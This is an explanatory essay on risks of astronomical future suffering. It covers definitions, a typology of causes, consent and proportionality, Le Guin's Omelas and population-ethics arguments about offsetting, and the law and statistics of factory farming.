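# Risks of Astronomical Suffering in the Long-Term Future

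## What astronomical suffering means and three principles for judging it

Astronomical suffering is suffering that far exceeds all that has occurred on Earth so far. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on that scale. Writers on ethics and the long-term future took up the idea because a civilisation that lasts for millions of years, or has no set end, could contain far more misery than history has held, as well as far more happiness. Judging whether such a future could contain vast suffering that its victims never agreed to requires some guesswork about technology, institutions and motives. It also requires a view about what makes suffering a wrong done to someone, since most people judge a tumour and a torturer very differently even when both cause equal pain.

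### Origin of the idea

In an early essay on the subject, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in charge of it. His examples were settlers taking wild animals to other planets, simulations detailed enough to contain minds that feel, and "suffering subroutines", software that resembles the brain's pain processes closely enough to feel pain. He revised the essay until 2019 and acknowledged that the largest source of future suffering may be something nobody has thought of yet.

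David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the idea its standard form in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), where they credited Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term". They objected to an older term, "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as a risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor thought this unfortunate because it puts the end of humanity and the creation of enormous suffering in the same category, although many people would not think the two equally bad.

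Max Daniel, a researcher at the same institute, introduced the idea to newcomers in a talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) then sorted the possible causes, and *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) brought together the causes, the moral arguments and the remedies researchers had suggested. These researchers are few, and their institutes favour moral views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, but readers can use their categories without sharing that priority.

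### Where to draw the line

The older definition compares suffering with past suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an encyclopedia entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on a forum for AI researchers, describes intense suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel used almost the same words in 2017. Althaus and Gloor's article instead refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". This phrase is vague on its own, but their next sentence explains that "significant" means significant compared with expected future suffering, so the two sentences give a single definition.

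"Expected" here has its statistical meaning, the sum of the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability. Althaus and Gloor count only "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

A hypothetical case shows how the two definitions differ. Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth to date. Suppose a civilisation spreads across the galaxy and nearly everyone in it lives well, but a rare and agonising disease strikes a small fraction of people. Because the population is so large, the disease causes 1,000 units of suffering in total, which clearly counts as astronomical on the older definition. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dreadful future containing a trillion units. That possibility adds a billion units to the expected total, about a million times as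 much as the disease, so the disease is probably too small to count on the newer definition.

Researchers at the institute changed the wording partly because of gentler cases of this kind. If the galaxy's only blemish is the occasional headache, a definition that looks at totals alone still flags an s-risk, and some readers took this to mean that the whole happy galaxy ought not to exist. (Strictly, the words "intense" and "severe" in the older versions should already have ruled headaches out.)

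A drawback of the newer definition is that its threshold depends on one's beliefs about the future. For someone who gives the dreadful future one chance in a trillion, that future contributes only one unit of expected suffering, and the disease accounts for most of the total. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the disease and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. That may be acceptable when the aim is to decide where to spend effort. The fixed standard is easier to use for moral questions, because whether a victim agreed to something does not depend on what else the future might hold.

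Either way, the threshold is high. Baumann requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists today, so he says that factory farming, despite its scale, does not qualify.

### How an s-risk differs from extinction

An s-risk would add bad experiences to the future, whereas extinction would end all experiences, good and bad. ignoranceprior and colleagues make a similar distinction between most existential risks, which would reduce the number of conscious experiences in the future, and those that are frightening because of the experiences they would cause.

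Daniel's version, in the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, uses two measures Bostrom had proposed, a risk's scope (how many it affects) and its severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is small in scope but severe, and a lifetime of inescapable torture is arguably more severe. Human extinction would affect all future generations and remove everything they might have valued. The s-risks Daniel described could affect all sentient life in the universe and would leave it in states that everyone wants to avoid.

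He presented s-risks as a class of existential risk, with the qualification that a future might hold vast suffering while civilisation thrives. In the Center on Long-Term Risk article, Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. There would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, but the unhappy would still outnumber the humans now alive by about a quadrillion to one. Althaus and Gloor class the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk, since nobody has gone extinct and civilisation has arguably reached its potential. A critic could reply that a civilisation with that much misery has failed to reach its potential, which would make every s-risk existential by definition. The disagreement is about offsetting, the idea that the happiness of some can make up for the suffering of others.

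The distinction matters in practice because measures against one of these risks may increase another, as *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) points out. Disaster shelters, for example, make it more likely that some people survive a catastrophe. Daniel thought they would leave the quality of the future roughly unchanged if people survived. Althaus and Gloor were less sure, and suggested that a society rebuilt by survivors might have worse values and fiercer arms races than the present one. None of them offered evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be.

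### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other aim. The people responsible may be indifferent to it, or they may prefer a painless method but refuse to pay for it. His examples include cheap production, experiments on beings that can feel, and entertainment. Violent video games, for instance, would cause suffering if their characters could feel. Entertainment doesn't fit the category neatly, because some audiences, such as the crowds at public executions, may want the pain itself.

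Suffering is agential when someone intends it. Sadism is the obvious motive, though perhaps a rare one. Baumann adds hatred between groups, threats that escalate during a war, and retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if no one benefits. DiGiovanni takes retributivism seriously because many people feel that those who break fundamental norms should suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. This feeling appears throughout history, so he sees little reason to expect it to fade unless people argue against it.

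Natural suffering arises without any agent's action, as when wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predation. The s-risk would be similar suffering on a great many planets. Baumann worries about this less than about the other two types because astronomers have found no life elsewhere. He also concedes that "risk" is an odd word for suffering that may already exist, and says the risk is then that people will not do what they could to reduce it.

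One practice can fall under two types. DiGiovanni treats slavery as mainly incidental, because slaveholders wanted labour and disregarded the harm to the people they enslaved, but he makes an exception for corporal punishment, which they inflicted on purpose. Wild animal suffering on a distant planet is natural if the animals evolved there, but Baumann calls it incidental if humans brought them.

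### Why space and digital minds enlarge the scale

Tomasik argues from physics that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Because of its size and distance from the Sun, the Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and living things use only a little of that. A civilisation that collected much more of the Sun's output could support far more minds than the Earth does, and then do the same at other stars.

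Digital minds, which run on computers, would remove further limits. Few planets can support animals, but Tomasik thinks close to 100% of planets could be turned into computers. Software can also be copied quickly, whereas he estimates that making another planet habitable would take thousands of years or more. People disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. If they can't, this part of the argument fails, leaving the part about the spread of biological life.

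More minds do not have to mean more suffering, but if their number grows a billionfold, the average suffering per mind has to fall to a billionth of its old level to keep the total the same. DiGiovanni draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid economic growth and also led to factory farming. One change can thus raise living standards for some beings and multiply misery among others. A larger number of minds would multiply happiness too, so the case for alarm depends partly on how one weighs happiness against suffering.

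### Consent, proportionality and torture

DiGiovanni notes that the definition of an s-risk doesn't require suffering to be involuntary. He considers only involuntary suffering because the claim that it is bad is less controversial. The definition also doesn't establish who has been wronged. Judging that requires separate moral principles, and this section relies mainly on three familiar ones.

**Consent** is a being's free and informed agreement to what someone does to it. The being must be able to agree or refuse. A competent adult who understands an operation and is free to refuse it can consent to it, but an infant or a chicken cannot. A being that does not exist yet cannot consent to being created, which matters a lot when the victims are future animals or software.

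Agreement under pressure does not count either. Daniel's talk gives an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator called Matt wants Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run a household. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If Greta then agrees, nobody should treat that as consent.

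When a being can't consent, people often appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what it would agree to if it understood the situation and could answer. Doctors justify treating unconscious patients this way, and it works fairly well because the treatment is for the patient's own good and most patients are glad of it afterwards. It works badly when the benefit goes to someone else. A laboratory that breaks a dog's leg for research can't plausibly claim the dog's hypothetical consent, as a vet who sets the leg could. The answer may also depend on when we imagine asking. A person might accept an hour of agony beforehand in return for years of happiness, beg for it to stop ten minutes in, and approve of the bargain a year later. There is no agreed rule for deciding which of these answers should count. The party that wants to impose the suffering is also often the one that decides what the victim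 would have said.

**Proportionality** covers two requirements. In punishment, the penalty must fit the offence, so twenty years in prison for stealing bread is wrong even if it would end theft. A being that has committed no offence cannot deserve punishment. Outside punishment, the harm must not exceed what its purpose justifies, which depends on how much good the purpose does and whether a less harmful method would achieve it.

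The two tests can give opposite answers. The long sentence for stealing bread fails the first test but might pass the second if it prevented enough theft. Conversely, a retributivist may think that a murderer deserves a severe penalty even if it deters and reforms no one. That penalty could fit the offence, but it fails the second test unless giving people what they deserve is itself a purpose.

Philosophers commonly define **torture** as the intentional infliction of extreme suffering on a non-consenting, defenceless being. The United Nations' legal definition is narrower. A factory owner whose fumes cause agonising illness may be culpable, but he is not a torturer because he does not intend the suffering. A patient who accepts surgery without anaesthetic is not being tortured because he has consented. Combat is not torture, even when a soldier suffers just as badly, because he can usually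 still fight back, flee or surrender.

Someone can intend suffering without valuing it for its own sake, as Matt does when he intends Greta to suffer in the hope of breaking her will. Daniel uses the story to show that terrible suffering can occur without an evil motive. Greta has refused and cannot escape, so the story meets every condition of the definition, although with one victim it is nowhere near an s-risk.

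Set against Baumann's types, the principles cover the ground unevenly.

| Type of suffering | Consent | Proportionality | Prohibition of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Applies, since someone imposes the suffering | Harm against purpose | Does not apply: nobody intends the suffering |
| Agential | Applies | Punishment against offence, or harm against purpose | Applies if the suffering is extreme and the victim non-consenting and defenceless |
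| Natural | Nobody imposes anything, so there is no one to ask for consent | Does not apply: no offence and no purpose | Does not apply: no torturer |

Natural suffering violates none of the three principles, however bad it gets. Anyone who thinks it matters morally has to appeal to something else, most obviously a duty to help. People disagree about how far such a duty extends to wild animals, let alone to animals on other planets.

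The incidental row is the more troubling one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel said that evil intent accounts for only "a tiny part of what we should be worried about". If he is right, the prohibition of torture, which many people regard as absolute, does not cover most of the danger. The consent principle does, but the likely victims are often beings that cannot give or refuse consent, and those in charge can always claim to know what the victims would have said. The remaining test weighs harm against purpose, so it can permit almost any harm if the purpose is grand enough.

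## Omelas: whether the happiness of many can justify the torture of a few

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a city that is perfectly happy apart from one child, who lives in a locked cellar, starved, naked and covered in sores. Everyone in Omelas knows about the child, and knows that if anyone took it out, washed it and fed it, the city would lose all its prosperity and delight that same day. Le Guin doesn't explain why, writing only, "Those are the terms." Young people are sickened and angry when they first see the child, but most of them later accept its suffering. A few walk out of the city alone and never come back.

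Le Guin credited the idea to the American philosopher William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James imagined millions of people living in permanent happiness on condition that one lost soul, far away, led a life of lonely torture. He thought we would find it hideous to enjoy happiness on those terms. Dostoevsky had published a version earlier, in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), where Ivan Karamazov asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to torture one small child to death if that would make everyone happy. Alyosha says he would not. Ivan is asking about setting up such a bargain, whereas Le Guin's characters inherit one.

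Suppose a future civilisation contains 10^16 people, all of them happy except one in a billion, who is tortured for life. The proportion of victims is far lower than in Omelas, but there are still ten million of them. That is probably too few to count as astronomical suffering, given how many people and animals have already suffered. But the future population could be larger. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. At the same rate, 10^19 of them would be victims, about a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived.

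### A wrong done to the child, or a bad city

Readers who refuse Le Guin's terms might think that a world containing Omelas is worse than a world without it, however happy the citizens are. Or they might think only that it is wrong for anyone to treat a child like that, however good the city is.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the second explanation is more plausible. Leaving the city does nothing for the child, so it makes little sense as an attempt to improve the world, but it does make sense as a refusal to be complicit. On this reading, the story supports rights as constraints, the view that some ways of using an innocent person are wrong no matter how much good they do. Mogensen tests this idea by imagining that the child lives in a far-off country and that Omelas does not depend on her misery, but that rescuing her would somehow destroy the city. In this version,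 he no longer judges that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, working with James's version, reports that he has the same reaction even after this kind of change. It is hard to know what to make of these conflicting intuitions, and the story alone can't settle the question.

The difference matters for the larger case. If the ten million are experimental subjects whose pain yields everyone else's medicine, a constraint against using people forbids the arrangement. If they have a rare disease that nobody can cure, no one is using them and the constraint does not apply. Since most of the suffering that worries researchers in this field would be incidental, a constraint of this kind leaves much of it untouched. (Whether even the constraint on torture gives way in an emergency is a question for the section on the legal ban.)

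### Gold cubes from the sky

An objection based on consent may cover more cases, because someone can impose suffering without aiming at it. The best-known argument is in a 1999 article by the philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin on whether people can claim damages for having been born. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a lecture handout on the article, uses the example of Jimmy to introduce the problem of whether anyone has harmed a person who has a painful and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without.

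Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable. He can neither visit nor contact them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man, whom Shiffrin calls Unlucky, keeps the gold and may admit that he is better off overall. Shiffrin still thinks the donor has wronged him and owes him something for the injury.

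A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while dragging him out of danger has done nothing wrong, even though the man didn't consent. According to Shiffrin, this is because we may harm people without their consent to save them from a greater harm, but not merely to give them a "pure benefit", meaning a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm.

The ten million are much worse off than Unlucky, who got five million dollars along with his broken arm. They endure a lifetime of torture, and the benefits go to other people. Creating the civilisation didn't spare anyone a greater harm either, since people who never exist don't miss anything.

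One objection is that the same reasoning seems to forbid having children. Every child will experience pain and grief and eventually die. None of them agreed to this, and not being born would not have harmed them.

Shiffrin accepts part of this. She regards having a child as morally mixed, though not always wrong, and thinks parents take on serious duties to make good the burdens they impose. This lets her distinguish a family from Omelas, because parents can care for their child, whereas Le Guin's terms forbid the city even to wash the child who suffers there. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, similarly considers children whose lives are not worth living but whose conditions someone could improve. Still, a duty to compensate doesn't explain why it was permissible to impose the burden.

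In *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* (2021), DeGrazia and Millum reject Shiffrin's idea of harm. They hold that you harm someone only if you make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A child born with a painful genetic disability would otherwise not have existed, so they deny that her parents harmed her by creating her. They prefer this account partly because it can explain why death is a harm. If harming someone meant putting them in a bad state, death would not count as a harm, since the dead (assuming no afterlife) are in no state.

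This excuses parents, but the same reasoning might excuse far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* warns that it extends to a "disturbingly large segment" of choices about the future, because so many affect who comes into existence. But in Derek Parfit's version, as Hanser states it in *Harming and Procreating*, the excuse covers only people who would not otherwise have existed and whose lives are worth living. A life of torture fails the second condition. And once a victim exists, leaving her in the cellar makes her worse off than letting her out, which is harm even on DeGrazia and Millum's account.

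I think the most damaging reply to the consent argument is that ordinary births are much riskier than the imagined future. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if one in a billion lived in unrelenting agony, one such child would be born every seven or eight years. The real rate is surely higher. Anyone who rejects the future of 10^16 people because it imposes a risk of torment has a stronger reason to reject ordinary parenthood. The consent argument is stronger against a society that could help its victims but doesn't.

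### Agreeing without knowing your place

If the victims cannot give actual consent, perhaps hypothetical consent is enough. We could ask whether someone would approve this future before learning which of its people they will be. They would face a one-in-a-billion chance of torture and otherwise be certain of a happy life.

Most people would probably accept a one-in-a-billion chance of thirty-two years of torture. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so the expected torture is about one second. People already take a roughly one-in-a-million chance of death, sometimes a horrible one, when they travel a few hundred kilometres by car to visit a friend. It is less obvious that they would accept if technology could keep victims alive for a billion years of torture, because the same odds would then give an expected year.

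The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of choice to support utilitarianism, arguing that a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would favour the highest average welfare. John Rawls, who made this kind of choice famous, gave his choosers no probabilities and argued that they would protect the worst-off position. They might well reject the future described here, but the question here includes the odds, which Rawls withheld.

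However, someone can accept a risk without accepting what happens when it comes true. A driver accepts some chance of being trapped in a burning car, but does not agree that passers-by should leave him there. If the gamble rules out rescue, the loser will beg for release, and it is unclear why an answer given in ignorance should override that. The person asked is also imaginary, and refusing would deprive them of a happy life only if they already existed before birth.

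The test also poses a problem for the opposite view. In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a critic of lexical views grants that it is almost inconceivable that he would accept extreme suffering for any reward. But he means suffering that is certain, since someone who refused every tiny chance of it could never cross a road.

### Offsetting and its opponents

Classical utilitarians add up happiness, subtract suffering and prefer the larger total. The imagined future has about a billion happy people for each victim, so they will approve of it unless a tortured life is more than a billion times as bad as a happy life is good. Even someone who gives suffering a thousand times the weight of happiness can easily approve of it.

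Suffering-focused ethical views give special priority to preventing suffering. Magnus Vinding, one of their main defenders, devotes a chapter of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) to the claim that creating happiness is wrong when it entails suffering. In his *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, he asks whether any amount of good can outweigh the extreme and unceasing suffering of, say, trillions of beings, a question he calls the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". He raises it because a very large civilisation would probably contain an enormous amount of extreme suffering, even if the proportion were tiny.

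Defenders of these views disagree about how far to take them. Some accept a lexical threshold, beyond which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* cites the philosopher Joseph Mendola, who would judge actions and institutions by the worst moment of experience in the world. Minimalist views, the subject of the Center's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), count nothing as a positive good, so on these views the best possible life is one with nothing bad in it.

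Critics of thresholds ask where the line falls. Pains can be ordered from a stubbed toe to fifty years of torture, with each only slightly worse than the one before. At each step, it seems better for one person to have the worse pain than for a million to have the slightly milder one. If that holds at every step, enough stubbed toes are worse than the torture. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds has to say that, at some step, one person having the worse pain is worse than any number of people having the slightly milder one. A contributor to *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, an online discussion, replies that nature has such jumps, since a single gamma ray can dislodge an electron and a trillion radio waves cannot. This shows that small things needn't add up to a large one, but physicists can measure and explain their threshold, and nobody has done the same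 for pain.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen gives the threshold view a more serious defence, although he does not endorse it. He derives it from five assumptions, each of which many people would accept separately:

- **Completeness.** Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Separability.** Adding the same unaffected people to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.
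- **The agony premise.** Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- **The outweighing premise.** However many happy people we add to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the overall change for the worse.

Let T be one tortured life, L be one life only just not worth living, and ≽ mean "is at least as good as". Suppose that T ≽ kL for some number k. Adding T to both sides gives 2T ≽ kL + T, and adding kL to both sides of T ≽ kL gives kL + T ≽ 2kL. By transitivity, 2T ≽ 2kL. Repeating these steps gives mT ≽ mkL for any m, which contradicts the agony premise, so T ≽ kL is false for every k. By completeness, a single tortured life is worse than any number of lives only just not worth living.

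Now take a population X and add any number of happy people, Y. By the outweighing premise, there is some number n of slightly bad lives (L) for which X is better than X + Y + nL. But one tortured life (T) is worse than nL, so X + Y + T is worse still. It would therefore be better to add nobody than to add Y and one tortured person, however many people Y contains and however happy they are. If so, one victim would be enough to make adding all 10^16 people worse than adding nobody, and this case has ten million victims.

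One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting either transitivity or separability. Mogensen cannot take the rejection of transitivity seriously, though Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have defended it. Rejecting separability means that the value of adding people may depend on others we cannot affect. Average utilitarians accept this, but Parfit objected that research into ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

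Completeness is easier to give up, because it is plausible that some populations cannot be ranked. But giving it up gains little. The remaining assumptions still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. That number might be ten billion, the figure the philosopher Tim Mulgan uses when he states the conclusion that the agony premise denies. The ten million tortured lives in our example would then be too few for us to conclude that their future is worse than adding nobody, but Mogensen shows that even one tortured life still prevents that future from being at least as good as adding nobody. With 10^28 people, a torture rate of one in 10^18 would be enough to reach ten billion.

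Those who reject the agony premise must usually accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Total utilitarians accept this conclusion, and some philosophers do not find it repugnant. One could instead say that neither population is better, but given that adding a bad life always makes things worse, this means giving up completeness. Combined with the other assumptions, this view also implies that the instant end of all sentient life would not make things worse if enough tortured lives lay ahead.

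The last possibility is to reject the outweighing premise and hold that some lives are so good that adding them justifies any number of lives only just not worth living. One theory of this kind gives each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains, and the second score only breaks ties. A tortured life presumably has a very bad first score, which enough excellent lives can offset. The drawback is that no number of beings whose suffering counts as trivial could outweigh the best human lives, and Mogensen points out that many animals might be in that position. This looks like the least objectionable option for someone who thinks happiness can offset torture, provided that the line between deep and trivial suffering is in the right place. Deciding where to draw that line is much the same problem that defenders of thresholds face.

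### Whether refusing to offset favours extinction

If no happiness can make up for a tortured life, and the future is almost certain to contain one, it seems better for humanity to die out. R. N. Smart made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, arguing that a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. Many philosophers regard this objection as decisive. *Against Suffering-Minimization*, a more recent essay, treats people's horror at the conclusion as evidence that they value other things besides the absence of suffering, including complexity and depth of experience.

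Simon Knutsson answered in *The World Destruction Argument* (2021) that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, a theory that maximises total welfare would require doing so. His reply doesn't make negative utilitarianism attractive, but it weakens the case for rejecting it on these grounds in favour of traditional utilitarianism.

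Mogensen offers two replies on behalf of the threshold view. The first is to set the threshold at suffering so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will ever experience it. This works in principle, but it removes most of the reason for holding the view. The second, better reply is that the view only ranks outcomes, so a person can accept it and still think that killing is wrong or that humanity is worth preserving for other reasons. Killing everyone would also mean killing billions of people without their consent, which should trouble anyone who objected to Omelas because consent was missing.

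None of this removes the claim that a painless and voluntary end, with nobody having any more children, would be better than going on. Some defenders of suffering-focused ethics accept that claim. In practice the choice is seldom between a future with victims and no future, and people who disagree about offsetting can still all try to prevent the torture. They disagree about whether to spend money on reducing the risk of extinction or on improving the future that survivors would have. That choice also depends on how good the future is likely to be, which is the subject of a later section.

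### How people weigh happiness against suffering

Philosophers' intuitions are a small sample. In a 2001 pilot study, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and 13 said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds.

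*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, on which worlds people think are better, rather than what people would be willing to do. In one experiment, 474 Americans were asked about either a population or a single life. The first group imagined 1,000 people, some with constant feelings like falling in love and the rest with feelings like being tortured, and said what percentage had to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each suffering one. The second group gave almost the same answer for the share of happy time in a life.

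Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers tried a scale from −100 to +100 with another 356 people. Required happiness averaged 72% when both feelings were extreme, 65% when both were mild, and 82% when mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering. In a third experiment, they told 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average for a population fell to 62%, but the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Part of the apparent extra weight on suffering therefore seems to come from people imagining it as more intense than happiness.

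The asymmetry disappeared when the researchers asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. But a seven-point scale leaves little room to express a very large difference. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses another of the experiments to argue that people are more sensitive to numbers when lives are miserable. Consistent with this, 69% of respondents to a survey by the economist Dean Spears preferred a smaller population of bad lives to a larger one, while only 46% preferred a larger population of excellent lives to a smaller one.

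Taken at face value, participants' average requirement of three happy people per victim is far exceeded by a future with a billion per victim. But an average can obscure a minority who would accept no victims at all, and the participants were judging a world of 1,000 people, not 10^16. A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, also wondered whether people asked about adding a person were thinking about that person's life or about its effects on everyone else. The Unjournal evaluation of Caviola and colleagues suggested testing whether participants would keep their answers after seeing the repugnant conclusions that can follow from them. The gap between the button study and the later experiments fits Mogensen's view of Omelas, since people can refuse to cause the pain while still judging a world that contains it to be good overall. This evidence is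 only suggestive, because just 14 people were pressed to give a number for the button.

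## Farmed animals, and wild animals carried to other planets

Industrial farming is the largest practice today that causes suffering to beings who never agreed to it. DiGiovanni thinks its rise plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. According to the figures he cites, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion. The human population roughly doubled over those fifty years, and the number of animals killed per person each year rose from under three to about nine.

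The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization counted more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for meat each year in the early 2020s. About nine in ten were chickens. The number has grown partly because people have shifted towards poultry, and one steer yields as much meat as a hundred or more chickens. A family that replaces beef with chicken, perhaps for the sake of the climate, eats far more animals.

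Fish are harder to count because governments report them by weight. The researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke divided each species' reported tonnage by its typical weight at slaughter and estimated that fish farms killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019, about nine times as many as in 1990. A similar calculation by the research group Rethink Priorities gave about 440 billion farmed shrimp a year (range 300 to 620 billion). It is uncertain whether shrimp feel pain. A 2021 review for the British government, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, found strong evidence of feeling in some crabs but much weaker evidence in the family that includes most farmed shrimp, partly because few people had studied them. If shrimp feel pain, they make up most of the farmed animals that can suffer.

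### A sow in a crate

On many American farms, a breeding sow spends most of her sixteen-week pregnancy in a metal crate about two metres long and sixty centimetres wide. She can stand up and lie down, but she can't turn around. The floor is slatted concrete so that manure drops into a pit, and she usually has no straw because it would block the slats. Shortly before she gives birth, workers move her to another narrow crate, with bars that stop her from rolling onto her piglets. They take the piglets away after about three weeks and soon inseminate her again. Many crated sows bite the bars for long periods or chew with nothing in their mouths, which vets regard as a sign of frustration.

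Farmers keep sows in crates because crates save space and labour, stop the sows from fighting and make it easy to feed each one separately. None of these aims requires the sows to suffer, so their suffering is incidental.

A sow cannot consent to being farmed, and the usual defence appeals to a kind of hypothetical consent, since she would never have lived without the demand for pork. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. At most, this argument justifies breeding her. DeGrazia and Millum extend the duty not to harm to any animal that can feel, and once she exists, a crate leaves her worse off than a pen with straw would.

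### Unnecessary suffering

Cruelty law in many countries already contains a version of the proportionality principle. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause an animal "unnecessary suffering". To decide this, courts must consider whether the accused could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. Judges applied a similar idea in *Ford v Wiley* (1889), where a farmer had sawn the horns off full-grown cattle, which made them easier to keep together and a little more valuable. The judges held that these advantages could not justify so much pain.

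That reasoning, applied strictly, would threaten much of modern farming. American states have mostly avoided the problem by exempting "customary" or "accepted" farming practices from their cruelty laws. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food, and the Department of Agriculture does not apply the humane slaughter law to poultry, which are the great majority of land animals slaughtered.

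Under an exemption for customary practice, a court only has to find out what other farmers do, and no longer weighs the sow's pain against the price of pork. A farmer can go to prison for letting one pig starve, but a method that hurts millions of pigs becomes legally safer as more farmers adopt it. In 1997, the English judge in a libel case that McDonald's brought against two London campaigners refused to treat a practice as acceptable merely because it was common, since the food industry would then be deciding what counts as cruel. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court struck down a rule that had classed routine farming practices as humane, but it let the state's rules on sow crates stand, and New Jersey didn't ban the crates until 2023.

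### Cage bans and public opinion

Legislators can also ban a method. The European Union outlawed bare "battery" cages for hens in 2012, and a year later it limited sow crates to the first four weeks of pregnancy and the period around birth. Larger hen cages with a perch and a nest remain legal in most member states. Each hen gets 750 square centimetres, somewhat more than a sheet of A4 paper. After about 1.4 million people signed a petition against all cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a complete phase-out by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, and in 2025 it renewed the promise and spoke of proposals towards the end of 2026.

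The United States has no federal ban on cages for hens, but around ten states restrict them. California's Proposition 12 also bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals, wherever the farm is. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. In July 2025 the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, while pork producers were asking Congress to override such state laws. About two in five American laying hens lived outside cages by 2024.

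Surveys suggest that many people oppose practices they pay for. In a 2023 Eurobarometer poll, 84% of Europeans said farmed animals should have better protection. The Sentience Institute, a research group, found in 2017 that 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming, and that three-quarters thought they usually bought meat, eggs and dairy from humanely treated animals. Given how most American farms operate, most of these buyers must be wrong. In 2008, about 63% of Californian voters supported an earlier cage law, although only a small share of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free, a difference economists call the vote-buy gap.

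The gap between the rules people support and what they buy need not be hypocrisy. One shopper who pays extra for eggs changes almost nothing, whereas a law binds everyone, so it can make sense to vote for a rule that one wouldn't follow alone. People can also tell a pollster they support a rule without paying anything.

### Whether the moral circle is widening

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a society takes into account. Since the nineteenth century, historians and philosophers have described it as widening from the family to the nation, then to all humans, and eventually to animals. The cage laws fit this account, as does the 2022 British law that recognises crabs and octopuses as sentient. On this view, factory farming is a temporary evil, though it now looks as permanent as slavery did for most of history. Cheap substitutes such as plant-based or cell-grown meat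 would end it even if people's sympathies grew slowly.

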